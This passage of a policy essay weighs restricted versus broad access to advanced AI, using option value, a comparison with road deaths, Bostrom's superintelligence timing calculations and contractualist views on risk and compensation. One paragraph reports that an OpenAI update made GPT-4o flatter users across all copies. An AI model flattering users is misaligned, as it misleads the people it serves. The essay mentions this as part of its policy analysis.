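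Waiting is better here only because the developer learns something. If the developer learned nothing during the year and published anyway, the expected value would be 5, and publishing at once would have been better. The value of a delay therefore depends largely on what the developer does with it, and two weeks of demanding tests could be worth more than a year without testing.

Some facts emerge only in public use, but a hosted release can reveal them while the developer can still withdraw the model. Arrow and Fisher found that uncertainty about environmental costs would, in certain important cases, justify some restriction of the activity, which is a milder conclusion than calling for a ban.

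Supporters of wide access also argue that restricting AI could do irreversible harm. A government can normally lift a restriction, but whoever has exclusive use of the strongest AI may become powerful enough to refuse, and society would then lose the option of sharing power later. This risk depends on how large an advantage exclusive access gives. Elections and courts could probably still end an arrangement that gave someone a few months' exclusive use of a model that finds software flaws, but they might not be able to end exclusive use of a system that could run an army.

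A restriction keeps more options open if it expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, and outsiders can inspect the model in the meantime. These conditions make it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent unnoticed, though they don't protect the public from a developer willing to ignore the law.

### How far the comparison with cars goes

Altman and Pachocki use cars to explain how society can live with a dangerous technology. They write that cars became broadly beneficial because societies developed seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licences, crash testing and better roads, and that "the goal wasn't to stop people from driving."

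Two items on that list are close to what safety advocates want. Driver's licences restrict driving to people who have passed a test, and crash testing checks a car's design before most buyers get the car. So the comparison supports widespread use with conditions, but leaves open how strict those conditions should be.

Driving is still very dangerous, though it has become safer. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or about 3,200 a day, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). They are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that deaths fell by 9% and the death rate per person fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion vehicles.

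Governments can make road rules in response to experience because crashes are frequent, mostly independent of each other and limited in size. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024, a fall of about 2,600. If deaths were independent, chance would usually move the yearly total by only about 200. Officials can therefore see a real change within a year, even if finding its cause takes longer. If a rule fails, the country still has its roads, hospitals and nearly all of its people, and can try another.

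Many AI harms recur in similar forms. A chatbot gives one person bad tax advice, a fraudster fools one customer, or a clinic's software misses one diagnosis. These cases are frequent enough that, if somebody records them, a society can adjust its rules as the numbers rise or fall.

Some everyday AI harms are less independent than car crashes, however. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, every copy had the same fault at once. The comparison with crashes still roughly holds, because OpenAI could also repair every copy at once and most of those affected could recover. It holds less well for a flaw in a popular open model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

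Learning from yearly deaths, as we do with driving, fails for engineered pandemics. Unlike a car crash, one infection can cause a million others. There is also no yearly total to learn from, and the first engineered pandemic could kill more people than decades of driving. A safety rule for pathogens therefore has to work before the first disaster.

More than half of the people who died on the roads in 2025 were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Much of the danger therefore fell on people outside cars, which again raises the objection from consent. A technology can also spread everywhere long before the protections do. Road deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region but rose by 17% in its African region.

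### What waiting costs

In the worked example, restriction yields annual benefits of 40 and broad access yields 100, so people lose 60 in benefits for each year of restriction. Some of these losses are irreversible. A student can still use a better tutor next year, but a patient may die waiting for a treatment.

Bostrom makes the most extreme version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

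His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

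A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model balances that gain against the deaths that occur in the meantime. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. In both cases, the developer would launch once the chance of killing everyone had fallen to about 19%.

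Most people would find that figure appalling, but it follows from the model's assumptions. The model counts only people alive now, so it treats extinction as the loss of eight billion lives and leaves out the generations who would have followed. Bostrom notes that an earlier paper of his, which did count them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile. The basic model also treats a 1,400-year life as worth 35 times a 40-year one. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, and when Bostrom allows for this, the delays get longer, though usually not by much.

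*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But in *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor as a case for acceleration and forget the qualifications. The reply was that the paper examines one moral consideration in isolation, which may be only part of a more plausible view.

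The paper supports wide release less than it first seems to. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system at scale, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says test results should determine how long the pause lasts. The developer would keep the system from the public during that time, which is a form of restricted access.

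He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, a temporary halt might become permanent, and the controls needed to enforce it might push the world towards totalitarianism. He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that kind of pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months.

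Restricting a model to vetted users loses only the extra good that public access would do. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are also the wrong measure of that loss, because patients don't need access to a model to benefit from a drug that a vetted laboratory discovers with it.

Suppose, for illustration, that public access would prevent one in a thousand of the world's deaths that vetted access would not. Delaying public access by six months would then lead to about 31,000 more deaths. Advocates of restriction ought to acknowledge this terrible loss. But the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of a pandemic that killed 31 million people by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The answer again depends on a small probability that nobody has measured.

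Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from haste, since they are more likely to die or suffer while they wait. Young people who live comfortably can be more patient. Officials weighing the harm of delay should remember that most decision-makers are probably in the second group.

### Harm to a few for the benefit of many

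All these sums depend on the assumption that enough small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to someone else, which many philosophers deny. Contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small objections can't be combined to outweigh a large one. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

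Under contractualism, a company could not justify a death by pointing to millions of people who write emails a little faster. But contractualism doesn't automatically favour caution, because not all of AI's benefits are slight. Someone whom a wider release would have saved from a fatal misdiagnosis has as strong an objection to restriction as a victim of misuse has to release.

Supporters of access can reply, though, that nobody can name the victims in advance. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this reasoning with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine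 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for the first.

The second vaccine will almost certainly fail to save some children, and about 1,000 will probably die. Frick would still choose it, because the doctors could tell every family that they had done what was best for their child, given what anyone knew at the time. Supporters of wide access can similarly argue that if AI improves everybody's prospects, each person has reason to accept a small risk of being harmed by it.

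Rüger doubts that not knowing who will die can make it permissible to let that person die. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must either let him kill the hostage in the weakest box or let flying glass disfigure the other 25, whose lives would then be worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage could be the one who dies. Letting that one die then gives each hostage a slightly better expected outcome (9.62 rather than 9.52), so Frick's view permits it.

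Frick's argument is harder to apply to AI in practice, because it requires that everyone's prospects improve, and some people face the risks of AI while getting little or nothing from it. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. If ten million people like Jeb each have a one-in-a-million chance of injury from falling aircraft parts, about ten of them will probably be hit. Jeb is one of them, and he loses an arm. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot but loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice is in much the same position.

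Endörfer thinks flying is permissible but society owes Jeb something. It could pay each person under the flight path 50 cents in advance, or pay $500,000 to each person who is injured. The two schemes pay the same amount on average, so they are equivalent under a theory that considers only people's prospects beforehand. Endörfer finds it callous to give a man 50 cents and tell him, after he has lost his arm, that he is owed nothing more. Generous compensation afterwards can also satisfy contractualists who judge a policy by its effects on actual victims, and who would otherwise have to ban almost every useful activity that foreseeably injures someone.

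Applied to AI, this would mean that companies profiting from wide access pay into a fund for people it harms, much as drivers carry insurance. The fund could repay stolen savings and help a clinic rebuild its records. It would have trouble with cases where nobody can tell which model a criminal used, unless it paid victims without requiring that proof.

Compensation cannot justify the risk of a catastrophe. The dead can't receive it, and a pandemic or a tyranny might destroy the institutions that were supposed to pay. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting the risks people live under as well as the harms that occur, which would give everyone exposed to such a threat an objection even in years when nothing happens. But a theory that considers only the strongest single objection can't easily explain why a billion deaths are worse than one. So even someone who objects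 to adding up small benefits needs some way to add up deaths, and then the unmeasured probabilities matter again.
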